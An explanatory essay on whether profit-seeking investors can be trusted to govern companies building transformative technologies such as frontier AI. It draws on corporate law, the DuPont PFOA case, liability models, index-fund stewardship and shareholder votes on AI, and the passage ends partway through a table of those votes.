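# Can investors seeking returns be trusted to steward transformative technologies?

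## What does it mean for investors to steward a technology?

Building a nuclear reactor, an airliner or a large AI model usually takes more money than a company's founders have. Most of it comes from outside investors who want it back with a profit, and many of them get some say over the company in exchange. Here, stewarding a technology means having the power to decide how a company develops and releases it, and using that power with care for everyone the technology affects. Some founders have doubted that investors can do this. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier AI developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both set out to insulate their boards from shareholders because they thought the profit motive was a poor check on the risks of their products, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025).

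### Shares, directors and managers

A company can raise money by borrowing, which commits it to repayment, or by selling shares, which makes the buyers part-owners and promises them nothing fixed. Common stock, the ordinary kind of share, entitles its holder to vote at shareholder meetings and to receive dividends, the part of the profits that the company pays out. If the company goes bankrupt, bondholders are paid first, then holders of preferred stock, and common shareholders get whatever is left, "which may be nothing", according to *Stocks*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Preferred stock usually carries no vote, but start-ups are often an exception. Their founders and employees typically hold common stock, while venture capitalists, who fund young companies, hold preferred stock, which may come with its own seat on the board.

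Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares and, in general, no more. This is limited liability. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, shareholders do not answer personally for the company's debts unless the charter says so or their own conduct makes them liable. The size of the harm the company has done makes no difference. (Delaware is the American state where OpenAI and Anthropic both incorporated, as a great many large companies do, so its law serves as the example throughout.)

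Shareholders control a company indirectly, by electing and removing its directors. A shareholder cannot order the company to delay a product, because under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board of directors manages the business or oversees those who do. The board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the chief executive. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter provides for an annual election of directors in which, by default, each share has one vote and the candidates with the most votes win. Anyone with just over half the votes can therefore normally fill every seat that is up for election, and can usually also remove directors between elections, with or without a reason.

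A private company has few investors, and they negotiate their terms. Before a company can first sell shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it must send the SEC a registration statement describing its business, risks and finances. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on June 1, which it said gave it the option to go public after the SEC finished its review, and filed the public version on October 26. In an IPO, the company receives the money from newly issued shares, and existing holders receive the money from any shares they sell. Afterwards the shares trade on an exchange, and the company receives nothing when one investor sells to another.

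Going public changes how a company's owners relate to it. The company must publish regular reports, including audited annual accounts, so outsiders learn far more about its finances, though not necessarily about its safety. Shareholders who dislike the company's course can sell within seconds, which is much easier than organising a vote. Where voting power is proportional to shares held, a bidder can buy a majority and install a new board.

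Many of the new shareholders will be arm's-length investors, meaning people or funds that supply capital for a financial return and have no other tie to the company and no part in running it. The clearest case is a universal owner, an investor such as a large pension or index fund that owns shares in nearly every listed company. A venture capitalist with a board seat is a borderline case. Amazon and Google own stock in Anthropic but are not arm's-length investors in it, because they are also its business partners.

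### Profits and votes can come apart

A share combines cash-flow rights, which are a claim to the company's profits, with control rights, which are the power to choose its directors and decide its course. The law allows a company to separate the two.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and its founder owns 2 million of them. With one vote per share, the founder has 2% of the profits and 2% of the votes, and the other shareholders can vote the founder out. If the charter instead gives each of the founder's shares 49.2 votes, the founder has 98.4 million votes to everyone else's 98 million. That is 50.1% of the total, though the founder still has a claim on only 2% of the profits.

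Suppose the company finds a fault in its main product, and fixing it before release would reduce profits by $1 billion. The founder, who has a 2% stake, would bear $20 million of that cost. The other shareholders would bear $980 million and could not overrule the founder's decision. A conscientious founder could therefore make the product much safer, mostly at the other shareholders' expense. But those shareholders also could not stop a reckless founder who wanted to be first to market, and a 2% stake would give that founder little financial reason to worry about what a disaster would do to the company's value.

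Share structures like this, in which some shares have more votes than others, are called multi-class, or dual-class when there are two classes. Companies usually adopt them so that founders keep control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. Anthropic has since gone further than the founder in the example. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) assigns 50.1% of the general shareholder vote to a single founder-held share that has no claim on profits.

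Big investors have fought these structures for years but keep buying the shares, which shows that a company can raise a great deal of money from people who have almost no say in it. They have not obviously lost money by doing so. In Ritter's data, dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4. That doesn't show that taking votes away from investors improves a company, since the founders best able to insist on keeping control may be those whose companies investors most want to own.

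Control rights can also go to someone who is neither a founder nor an investor. Delaware allows a charter to give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and normally only that class can then remove them without cause. A company can use this to create a mission guardian, a person or body not chosen by investors, with the power to put the company's stated purpose above investors' returns. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects a majority of the company's board, is designed to be one. An older arrangement, more common in Europe, is the industrial foundation, a self-governing foundation that holds the controlling stake in a business. Workers can also have control rights through codetermination, the legal right of employees to elect some of a company's directors.

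### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and those it is run for, so they cannot simply do whatever the people who elected them want. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, loyalty means acting in good faith for the company and its stockholders rather than for oneself, and it rules out breaking the law to make a profit. Care means making informed decisions, and courts find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent. A company's charter may excuse directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, but not the duty of loyalty.

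Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek to maximise its long-term value for shareholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end, as Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) restated in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* Taken literally, this duty would forbid a board to give up profit purely to protect strangers. In practice boards have a lot of discretion, because under the business judgment rule courts do not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly. A board that delays a dangerous product can nearly always argue that a disaster would have been worse for shareholders, though it could usually have found an argument for releasing the product too.

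The duty is different in a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected by what the company does. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires such a company to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its purpose. But enforcement is limited. Directors have no direct duty to the people the purpose is meant to benefit. A decision about the balance stands if it was informed and disinterested, and if at least one person of sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over such a decision, and they must together own at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

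Cook's case involved MPower, a PBC that lends to international students. Its debt terms required it to have $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it was short of that amount. Two of its lenders, which already owned about a quarter of the stock, offered $20 million on terms that would let them convert their existing loans into shares and own nearly 85% of the stock. According to the plaintiffs, holders of more than half the stock asked for a shareholder vote and never got one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal, and other shareholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company can expect a court to examine whether they reasonably sought the best price. Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price, and dismissed the suit because the committee's decision fell within the statutory protection.

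The dispute was about price and dilution, and nobody claimed that MPower had betrayed its students. The ruling establishes that PBC status frees directors from shareholders to some degree, but the students gained no power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that some scholars think the form is nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects most ordinary boards that take other people's interests into account. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* nonetheless suggested that the duty to balance shareholders' interests with those of others could lead some investors to value Anthropic's shares lower.

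### Transformative technologies

For most products, none of this matters much to outsiders. A bad restaurant loses its customers and then its owners' money, but it does little harm to the neighbours. Here, a technology counts as transformative if it has large effects on people who are neither customers nor owners, its harm may be irreversible, and knowledge of its dangers is held mainly by the company that builds it.

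An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the company and so does not enter its profits. Benefits count too, so the most cautious controller is not necessarily the best steward. Withholding a useful medicine also hurts people who have no vote in the company. Irreversibility matters because societies often handle dangerous products by letting accidents happen, compensating the victims and tightening the rules, which fails if the first accident is bad enough. Concentrated knowledge weakens outsiders, including regulators and most shareholders, because they may learn of a danger only when the managers choose to disclose it or when something goes wrong. Nuclear power fits the description fairly well. Aviation, health care and car making fit it only in part, which limits how far their history can be a guide to AI.

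### Three claims and one standard

People who distrust investor control tend to make three claims at once. The first is that a company controlled by arm's-length, return-seeking investors takes less care over safety than it would under someone else. The second is that mission-bound control does better, whether by appointed guardians, a foundation or a board with a public purpose among its duties. The third is that workers do better, because they see the dangers first and may be exposed to them. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others, so investors might be poor stewards and guardians no better.

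A fair comparison needs the same four tests for every kind of controller.

- **Knowledge:** does the controller know of the danger, or have the means to find out in time?
- **Exposure:** does the controller bear the cost if things go wrong?
- **Power:** can the controller actually stop or change what the company is doing, including when that is expensive?
- **Accountability:** does the controller answer to anyone who can impose a penalty for getting it wrong?

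The founder with 2% of the profits and 50.1% of the votes probably knows enough to be a steward and certainly has power over the board. The founder's exposure is doubtful, because 2% of a huge company may be their whole fortune but is a tiny part of the harm a transformative technology could do. The founder does badly on accountability, since the other shareholders can't win a vote even if they all combine. A saver whose pension fund owns a few of the same shares has little knowledge and no practical power, but may well live among the people an accident would hurt. Accountability also depends on whom a board answers to. Being accountable only to people who profit from speed gives it no particular reason to slow down.

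Arguments about AI companies often confuse whether investors want the wrong thing with whether they have any control. Taking votes away from investors might help if they want profit at the expense of safety and also choose the board. If they already have no votes, any remaining pressure for profit must come from something else. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies may have been "solving for the wrong variable" by weakening shareholders, because employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits push just as hard for them. Investors can also have influence without a majority of votes. MPower's lenders owned only about a quarter of its stock when they made their offer, but they had leverage because the company was running out of cash. An accident at an investor-financed company is therefore weak evidence against investors until one knows who chose the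 board, who could cut off the money, and what they asked the managers to do.

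## Why might investors seeking returns spend too little on safety?

Even careful, patient shareholders may want a company to spend less on safety than would be best for everyone. Some of the harm the company does may fall on people who can't make it pay for the damage. The law limits how much shareholders can lose. Buyers can't write a contract that rules out every way the company could make its product worse. Investors may also give too little weight to the future, and public debate often blames that alone. More patience would fix only that last problem, so it matters which problem a company has.

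### Harm the company does not pay for

A profit-maximising company compares what a precaution costs with what it saves the company. Harm to outsiders (an externality) counts only if a court, a regulator or angry customers make the company pay for it. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) expresses this as a formula in which polluting is profitable if B > π(L + R), where B is the benefit to the company, π is the chance of getting caught, and L and R are the resulting legal penalties and lost business.

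They applied the formula to a decision that DuPont, the American chemical company, made in 1984. Lawsuits later made thousands of its internal documents public, so they could reconstruct what its executives knew. DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By the early 1980s its scientists knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water around the plant and found PFOA in it. Executives met that May to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but reduce the emissions, or carry on unchanged. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they carried on, and the company more than doubled its production of PFOA.

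An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, a total that Shapira and Zingales value at $18.8 million in 1984 dollars. They put the harm to health at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people most exposed and ignoring all damage to the environment, so for society the incinerator was well worth its cost. DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in fines, settlements, and health research and monitoring, but nearly all of it more than 20 years after the meeting. Discounted at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on US Treasury bills at the time, those payments were worth only about $100 million in 1984. Spending $18.8 million to avoid them made financial sense for DuPont only if the chance of having to pay was at least 19%.

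Shapira and Zingales doubt that the executives thought the chance was that high, because it took a run of bad luck for DuPont to pay as much as it did. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case against it through a family connection. DuPont's own lawyers wrote frank emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's supreme court had just begun to let people exposed to a toxin claim the cost of medical monitoring. The plaintiffs' lawyers then spent settlement money on a health study with 65,000 participants, which linked PFOA to the six diseases. If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%. That figure understates DuPont's risk a little, since other lawyers with other evidence might also have caught it.

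DuPont could also influence its chance of getting caught. American law exempted chemicals already in use in 1976 from most testing, so regulators depended on what companies told them. DuPont reported PFOA under several names. When it measured levels above its own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the health effects further, but executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

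Shapira and Zingales conclude that polluting may well have been the best decision for shareholders. Most of the directors had bonuses tied to the company's earnings, which gave them reason to care about shareholders' returns. But the documents do not show that anyone consciously chose to harm the neighbours, and a memo from the meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard. The 19% figure leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation, although the executives involved had died, retired or otherwise escaped attention by the time the story broke. One case can't show how common such decisions are. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont partly because it looked like an unlikely offender, a rich company with a reputation for thinking long term and looking after its neighbours.

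The long delay before the penalties made polluting more attractive. Suppose the owners had adjusted for inflation, at the 4.2% a year that Shapira and Zingales assume, but otherwise counted a dollar in 2017 the same as a dollar in 1984. They would then have valued the penalties at about $370 million, compared with roughly $30 million for running the incinerator until 2013, and the break-even chance of having to pay would have fallen to about 8%. But even owners this patient would have polluted if they expected to get away with it, and owners who discounted at 9.8% would have found the incinerator worth building if punishment had been certain.

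### Losses that stop at the company's assets

DuPont could afford its penalties, but many companies could not pay for the worst harm they might do. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility can lose only its $100 million, however much a court awards, and limited liability keeps the victims from collecting the rest from the shareholders. The utility may therefore build a plant that it shouldn't and spend too little on making it safe.

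A version of Shavell's model with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a company spends s billion dollars on safety, and the chance of a disaster is p(s) = 0.10 × e^(−s). With no spending the chance is 10%, and each additional $1 billion removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The disaster would do $1,000 billion of harm, and the company is legally liable for all of it.

The best choice for society minimises the cost of safety plus the expected harm:

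s + 0.10 × e^(−s) × 1,000 = s + 100e^(−s)

The sum of safety spending and expected harm is lowest when another dollar of safety spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. If s is safety spending in billions of dollars, setting the derivative, 1 − 100e^(−s), to zero gives e^(−s) = 0.01, so s = ln 100, or about 4.6. The best amount for society is therefore about $4.6 billion, which leaves a 0.1% chance of disaster.

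Suppose the company is worth $100 billion. If the disaster happens, its shareholders lose all of that but no more, so they want to minimise s + 10e^(−s). The derivative is 1 − 10e^(−s), which is zero when s = ln 10, or about 2.3. They spend half as much as would be best for society and leave a 1% chance of disaster, which is ten times the best level. This result doesn't depend on shareholders being impatient, because they count the loss of their $100 billion in full.

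| Most the decision-maker can lose | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion (all the harm) | $4.6 billion | 0.1% | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | $2.3 billion | 1% | $10 billion |
| $10 billion | nothing | 10% | $100 billion |

The shareholders of the $100 billion company save $2.3 billion on safety and add $9 billion to the expected harm. For shareholders of a $10 billion company, not even the first dollar of safety spending is worthwhile. An externality can produce the same numbers. A company worth $2,000 billion whose victims could win only $100 billion in court would also spend $2.3 billion. Stronger liability law would change that company's decision, but not the decision of the company worth only $100 billion.

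The model is simplified in several ways. Nobody knows p(s) for a new technology, and a single dollar figure for the harm doesn't show whether it can be repaired. Some safety spending pays for itself by making the product better. A company that moves slowly may lose out to rivals, while diversified owners may hold shares in other companies that the disaster would hurt. The example also assumes that the company should go ahead with the project. Shareholders expect safety and disaster to cost them $3.3 billion in total, so they would approve a project that earned $5 billion before those costs. Society would be better off without it, because even with the best precautions, the safety spending and expected harm total $5.6 billion.

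Shavell considers several remedies, and each has limits. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful. In the example, though, proper care costs $4.6 billion and gambling costs shareholders $3.3 billion, so they would still gamble. Only a company worth more than about $370 billion would choose to comply. Owners who care only about average returns would not buy liability insurance voluntarily, because most of the premium would cover losses they would never have to bear. Compulsory insurance for the full harm would lead to the right level of care if insurers could observe the company's precautions and set the premium to match. If they couldn't, the company would have no financial reason to take any care. Safety regulation is limited by what the regulator knows. The threat of prison can influence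 people who have little money to lose, but enforcing it is expensive for society.

Limited liability can also encourage shareholders to take risks. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, explained this with a company that has borrowed most of its money. Suppose it owes $90 million and can choose between a project that is certain to bring in $100 million and one that is equally likely to bring in $200 million or nothing. Both are worth $100 million on average. The safe project leaves shareholders with $10 million, while the gamble leaves them with $110 million half the time, or $55 million on average, at the lenders' expense. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker with borrowed money when one's own stake is small. Lenders who expect this pay less for the company's bonds, so the owners bear some of the cost, but people living near a chemical plant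 have no equivalent way to charge it for the risk.

A 1998 US Supreme Court decision, United States v. Bestfoods, let economists measure whether limited liability changes what companies do. American law can make companies pay to clean up toxic sites, and if a subsidiary is insolvent, the government may try to collect from its parent. Courts in some parts of the country had made parents pay if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere used a much narrower test. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent must pay only if it operated the polluting site itself or had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses data from 1994 to 2003 to compare plants in the places where parents gained protection with plants where the narrow test already applied.

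Over the five years after the decision, toxic emissions into the ground rose 5–9% at the first set of plants relative to the second. The first set also did 15–17% less to reduce pollution by changing their production processes. Akey and Appel found no change in output or employment that could explain the rise. The effect was strongest among subsidiaries with weak finances, where a parent's protection is most likely to matter.

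The plants reported their own emissions, though the government audits them. The decision also protected parent companies, not individual shareholders, who already had limited liability. A rise of 5–9% is much smaller than the tenfold difference in the invented example, but it is better evidence of cause and effect than one scandal could be, because the decision changed the rules for some plants and not for similar ones.

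### Quality that no contract can specify

A company may also neglect safety when its customer would pay for more of it. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself, such as a prison, and when it should pay a contractor. A contract can set the number of inmates and the price, but it can't anticipate everything. The contractor may be able to hire fewer or cheaper guards without breaking the contract, even though this makes the prison more dangerous.

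In the model, whoever owns the prison decides which changes to make. A private owner keeps all the savings from cutting costs and ignores the damage to quality. To profit from improving quality, the owner has to negotiate a higher price with the government, and gets half the gain. A manager employed by the government needs its approval for both kinds of change, so the manager has to take the damage into account but also earns less from good ideas.

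Suppose it takes $5 million worth of effort to find a way to cut costs by $10 million, and the cut does $8 million of damage to quality. A private owner makes the cut and gains $5 million, although society loses $3 million. A public manager does not, because they could get at most half of the $2 million left after subtracting the damage. If the same effort instead produced an improvement worth $12 million, the private owner would get $6 million and go ahead. A public manager whom the government could easily replace might get only $3 million, and so would not make the improvement.

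In this model, private ownership therefore always lowers costs, but it may raise or lower quality. Private ownership is better if cost-cutting does little damage to quality. Public ownership is better if the damage is nearly as large as the savings, and either quality improvements matter little or public managers have about as much reason as contractors to make them. Private owners have exactly the right incentives where customers can judge quality and switch between competing suppliers. Airline passengers can judge legroom, for example, but they can't judge maintenance.

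The model sets the interest rate at zero, so impatience plays no part in its results. It covers contractors who run their own businesses, but Hart and colleagues expect much the same from companies with outside shareholders, because shareholders and managers can share the savings. They also note that regulation is a kind of incomplete contract. A company can follow every rule and still save money on whatever the rules leave out, and with a new technology the regulator may not yet know what to require. The model probably understates the problem for dangerous products, because it assumes that the damage from a cost cut never exceeds the savings.

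### Impatience

Short-termism means giving future profits and losses too little weight. Suppose the disaster in the worked example would happen ten years from now, and shareholders count a loss that far away at half its value. They then act as if they had $50 billion to lose. They spend $1.6 billion on safety instead of $2.3 billion, and the risk rises from 1% to 2%. Persuading them to give future losses full weight would bring the risk back down to 1%, but not to 0.1%, because the other $900 billion of harm would still fall on other people.

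Many prominent people think impatient shareholders do serious damage. Columbia University's *Mark Roe on Leo Strine and the Big Picture* lists among them Joe Biden, the investor Warren Buffett and Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware's supreme court. They argue that shareholders press companies to put immediate profits ahead of lasting growth, and some blame activist investors in particular. Safety spending would be easy to cut under that pressure, because the saving shows up in the next set of accounts, while a resulting accident may not happen for years, by which time the shareholders may have sold.

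Mark Roe, a professor at Harvard Law School, argues in *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022) that critics blame short time horizons for social problems that have other causes, and that longer horizons would have little or no effect on climate change. This fits the logic of externalities, since an oil company's shareholders do not pay for most of the damage from its emissions, however long they hold their shares.

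Roe also doubts that impatience is doing much harm to the economy. If it were, companies should be cutting research and development, which costs money now and pays off later. But *Looking for the Economy-Wide Impact* (2022), a chapter in Roe's book *Missing the Target*, reports that corporate spending on research and development has grown faster than the economy. Some studies look at particular kinds of company, such as those whose executives can soon cash in their stock options or those that hedge funds have targeted. Roe warns in the article *Stock Market Short-Termism* (2022) that such results need not hold for the economy as a whole.

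This is a strong reply to the claim that short-termism is holding back the whole economy, but it is less reassuring about safety. Research spending can rise while safety spending falls, and investors can value a new product more easily than an avoided accident. The argument about scale also matters less for a technology that only a few companies build. A rival may take up a promising research project that an impatient company drops, but it cannot undo that company's accident. Impatience may well make particular companies more dangerous even if Roe is right about the economy.

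### Are AI companies an exception?

AI executives generally accept that their technology gives them special responsibilities. Robert Armstrong argued in the Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies* (April 2026) that this will not change how their companies behave. Armstrong expects them to maximise shareholder returns up to the limits of the law, and to choose profit whenever it conflicts with their principles. Armstrong thinks the profit motive usually serves the common good, but that companies deal with their externalities only when someone forces them to.

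Armstrong's main evidence is the amount of money involved. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion in one funding round, from investors who wanted a high return and knew the industry would soon need more money. Armstrong thinks investors will get rid of chief executives who are too cautious, and that rivals will overtake companies that put safety first. He accepts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sincerely wants to steer AI away from harm, but calls his words "just noise" compared with the incentives.

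The prediction that investors will sack cautious executives is the weakest part of the case. Outside shareholders can't elect a majority of Anthropic's board, so they can't vote to replace Amodei with someone less careful. They can refuse to supply more capital, which may be enough of a threat to a company that needs a great deal of it. Armstrong also gives no example of an AI company dropping a precaution to make more money. The column argues from incentives, and DuPont's decision shows that incentives can lead a respected company to put profit first, but not that they always do.

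Armstrong favours legal liability as a remedy, similar to the law on explosives, so that investors have their own money at stake in safety. This would help where AI companies can now leave other people to pay for an accident. It would help less with a disaster whose damages exceed what the company is worth. In the worked example, the company was already legally liable for the full $1,000 billion, and its shareholders still chose ten times the risk that would have been best for everyone.

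## What could make investors protect safety?

Accidents cost shareholders money. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling for BP, killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. BP's shares lost about half their value in two months, and the disaster eventually cost the company more than $60 billion. Boeing's shareholders also lost heavily after two of its airliners crashed. Even in the worked example where shareholders can lose only $100 billion of a $1,000 billion disaster, self-interest leads them to cut the risk from 10% to 1%. Defenders of capital markets think that share prices, lawsuits and votes strengthen this motive, and that many investors have reasons to go further.

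### Prices, lawsuits and votes

A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, so a decision that endangers distant profits should lower the share price today. If a company will earn the same profit every year forever, and investors discount the future at 8% a year, about 46% of its value (1/1.08¹⁰) comes from profits more than ten years away. Even a shareholder who plans to sell next month has a reason to care about those profits, because the buyer will be paying for them.

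This works only if investors know about the danger, and DuPont kept its knowledge of PFOA largely to itself for years. American law requires listed companies to describe their main risks, and lets investors sue if misleading statements cost them money. *Shareholders say Microsoft’s AI story doesn’t match reality as Azure's growth plateaus* (Okemwa, 2026) reports on a suit alleging that Microsoft made overly optimistic claims about its AI assistant, Copilot, and its partnership with OpenAI. That dispute is about commercial prospects, but a company that lied about a dangerous fault could face the same kind of suit. The damages would go to investors, however, not to the people the fault had hurt. The threat of a suit may also discourage companies from making specific promises about safety, since investors could sue over a broken promise.

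Shareholders can also replace managers they consider reckless. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, argued that the company was badly prepared for a world that burns less oil. It persuaded much larger investors to help it elect three new directors. Outside shareholders couldn't do this at a company whose founders hold most of the votes.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic about AI's investors, who they think "have priced speed, not risk". They point to the computing contracts that Anthropic signed in the eleven months to August 2026, worth up to $517 billion by one estimate, and argue that companies won't be able to slow down with so much capital committed. The contracts show that a great deal of money depends on rapid growth, but not that investors have overlooked the danger. An investor who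 understood the danger might still back a risky company if other people would bear most of the harm from a disaster.

### Should owners want anything besides profit?

The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic defence of profit-seeking in a 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine*. He argued that managers work for the shareholders and should make them as much money as possible while obeying the law, following ordinary ethical custom and avoiding fraud. In his view, a manager who gives up profit for a social cause is spending other people's money, in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it without having been elected. He thought shareholders who care about the cause could donate their own dividends.

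Friedman's argument relies on governments to make harmful conduct illegal or expensive, so it is weakest where laws do not yet adequately cover a technology. According to Roe's *Why Shareholder-Driven Corporate Social Responsibility Failed* (2026), the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak think the argument needs reassessing wherever government works imperfectly.

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue, in reply to Friedman, that shareholders care about more than money and that a company should serve what its shareholders want. Donating dividends is a good substitute for preventing harm only if repairing the harm costs no more. DuPont's shareholders could not have removed PFOA from the blood of the company's neighbours for anything close to the price of the incinerator.

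Hart and Zingales therefore want shareholders to vote on such choices. Voting with their conscience costs small investors little. Someone who owned a millionth of DuPont would have borne $18.80 of the incinerator's $18.8 million cost, and many people would pay that to protect 70,000 others. Conscience has less effect when shareholders decide whether to sell. A bidder that cares only about money can offer more than a clean company is currently worth, because it plans to make the company dirtier and more profitable. Each small shareholder reasons that their own sale won't decide the outcome, and takes the money. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift", a phrase later used in the title of a *Harvard Law Review* article.

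The argument is persuasive about what shareholders might choose if someone asked them a clear question, but usually nobody does. Many people own shares through funds, whose managers cast the votes and have a duty to look after their clients' money.

### Investors who own a slice of everything

A universal owner could have a selfish reason to stop a company from harming strangers if the harm would also hurt other companies it owns. Madison Condon made this case in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). As Roe explains it, the owners of a polluting company used to keep the profits while another company's owners bore the damage. An index fund owns shares in both companies, so its losses on one offset its gains on the other. Index funds now hold about a fifth of the American stock market.

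Jeffrey Gordon's *Systematic Stewardship* (2022) applies similar reasoning to risk. Owning many companies protects an investor from the failure of any one of them, but not from a shock to the whole economy, such as a financial crisis or severe climate change. An index fund can't avoid such a shock by picking better stocks, but it can press companies not to cause one.

The worked example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the disaster would destroy the $100 billion company and also wipe $400 billion off its shareholders' other investments. They now have $500 billion at stake, so they want to minimise

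s + 0.10 × e^(−s) × 500 = s + 50e^(−s)

where s is again safety spending in billions of dollars. The minimum is at s = ln 50, or about 3.9, which leaves a risk of 0.2%.

| What the owners can lose | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Safety spending plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (this company) | $2.3 billion | 1% | $12.3 billion |
| $500 billion (this company and other holdings) | $3.9 billion | 0.2% | $5.9 billion |
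| $1,000 billion (all the harm) | $4.6 billion | 0.1% | $5.6 billion |

The risk is still twice what would be best for society, but the total cost is only about $0.3 billion above the minimum. If universal owners behaved like this, they would solve most of the problem.

These investors may not protect safety, however. The example assumes that half the harm falls on companies they own. Roe notes that investors have less interest in preventing harm when ordinary citizens bear it instead. A universal owner also shares in the benefits of a new technology. If AI makes thousands of other companies more profitable, an index fund could want its AI companies to move faster than shareholders who own only those companies would choose, even if the profits came partly from replacing workers.

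The other difficulty is that every owner would rather someone else did the work of pressing the company to spend more on safety. Suppose one fund manager's clients own 5% of the company and 5% of the other investments at risk. Raising safety spending from $2.3 billion to $3.9 billion costs the owners $1.6 billion and cuts their expected losses from $5 billion to $1 billion. The net gain is $2.4 billion, of which this manager's clients receive $120 million. But if the manager charges a fee of 0.05% a year, its own revenue rises by only $60,000 a year. Rival index funds hold the same shares and would get the same benefit for nothing, so campaigning for the change wouldn't help the manager attract clients. An activist hedge fund has a stronger motive, because it can buy a large stake in one company and keep more of the gain, but it then has less reason to care about damage to other companies.

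### Why markets cannot price extinction

The argument from self-interest fails if the disaster would kill everyone. Suppose two AI companies will earn identical profits as long as humanity survives, but one has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction and the other has a 5% chance. Their shares should sell for the same price, because the profits are the same in every future where anybody can collect them.

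A trader who thinks a share is too expensive can normally sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. The sale pushes the price down. But a trader who correctly expects human extinction can't make money this way, because nobody would be left to pay the winnings or spend them.

Comparing share prices with bond prices doesn't reveal the risk of extinction either. Suppose a share will pay $200 next year and a bond will pay $100, unless humanity dies out first. If the chance of extinction is q, the expected payments are $200(1 − q) and $100(1 − q). The share is worth twice as much as the bond whether q is zero or 50%.

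Market prices could partly reflect the risk of extinction. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023) that people who expected the world to end soon would save less and borrow more, which would push interest rates up. A trader could gain a little by borrowing money and spending it early. But rates would also rise if people expected AI to make them much richer, so a rise would be hard to interpret. Higher rates would also affect every borrower, not just the company causing the danger.

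Markets can better discourage disasters that they would survive. Investors can lower the share price of a company that might have to pay for a serious accident, though only until the shares are worthless. This gives the company a reason to prevent such an accident, and some of the same precautions might prevent a larger one.

### What shareholders have asked AI companies to do

Votes on shareholder proposals give some evidence of what investors want in practice. An SEC regulation, Rule 14a-8, lets even small shareholders put a proposal on a company's ballot, although the result usually isn't binding. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. (Glass Lewis advises investors on how to vote.)

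The table shows the main AI-related votes. The figures come from Glass Lewis, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), *Meta AGM Results*, Microsoft's published voting results (2025), and two entries in a database run by the investor network PRI: *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta* and *Report on Ethical AI Data Acquisition and Usage at Apple Inc*.

| Company | Subject of the proposal | 2025 meeting | 2026 meeting |
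|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Oversight of data used in AI | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| Alphabet | AI-generated misinformation | no vote | 9.3% |
| Alphabet | Meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Alphabet | Making the audit committee responsible for AI | no vote | 3.7% |
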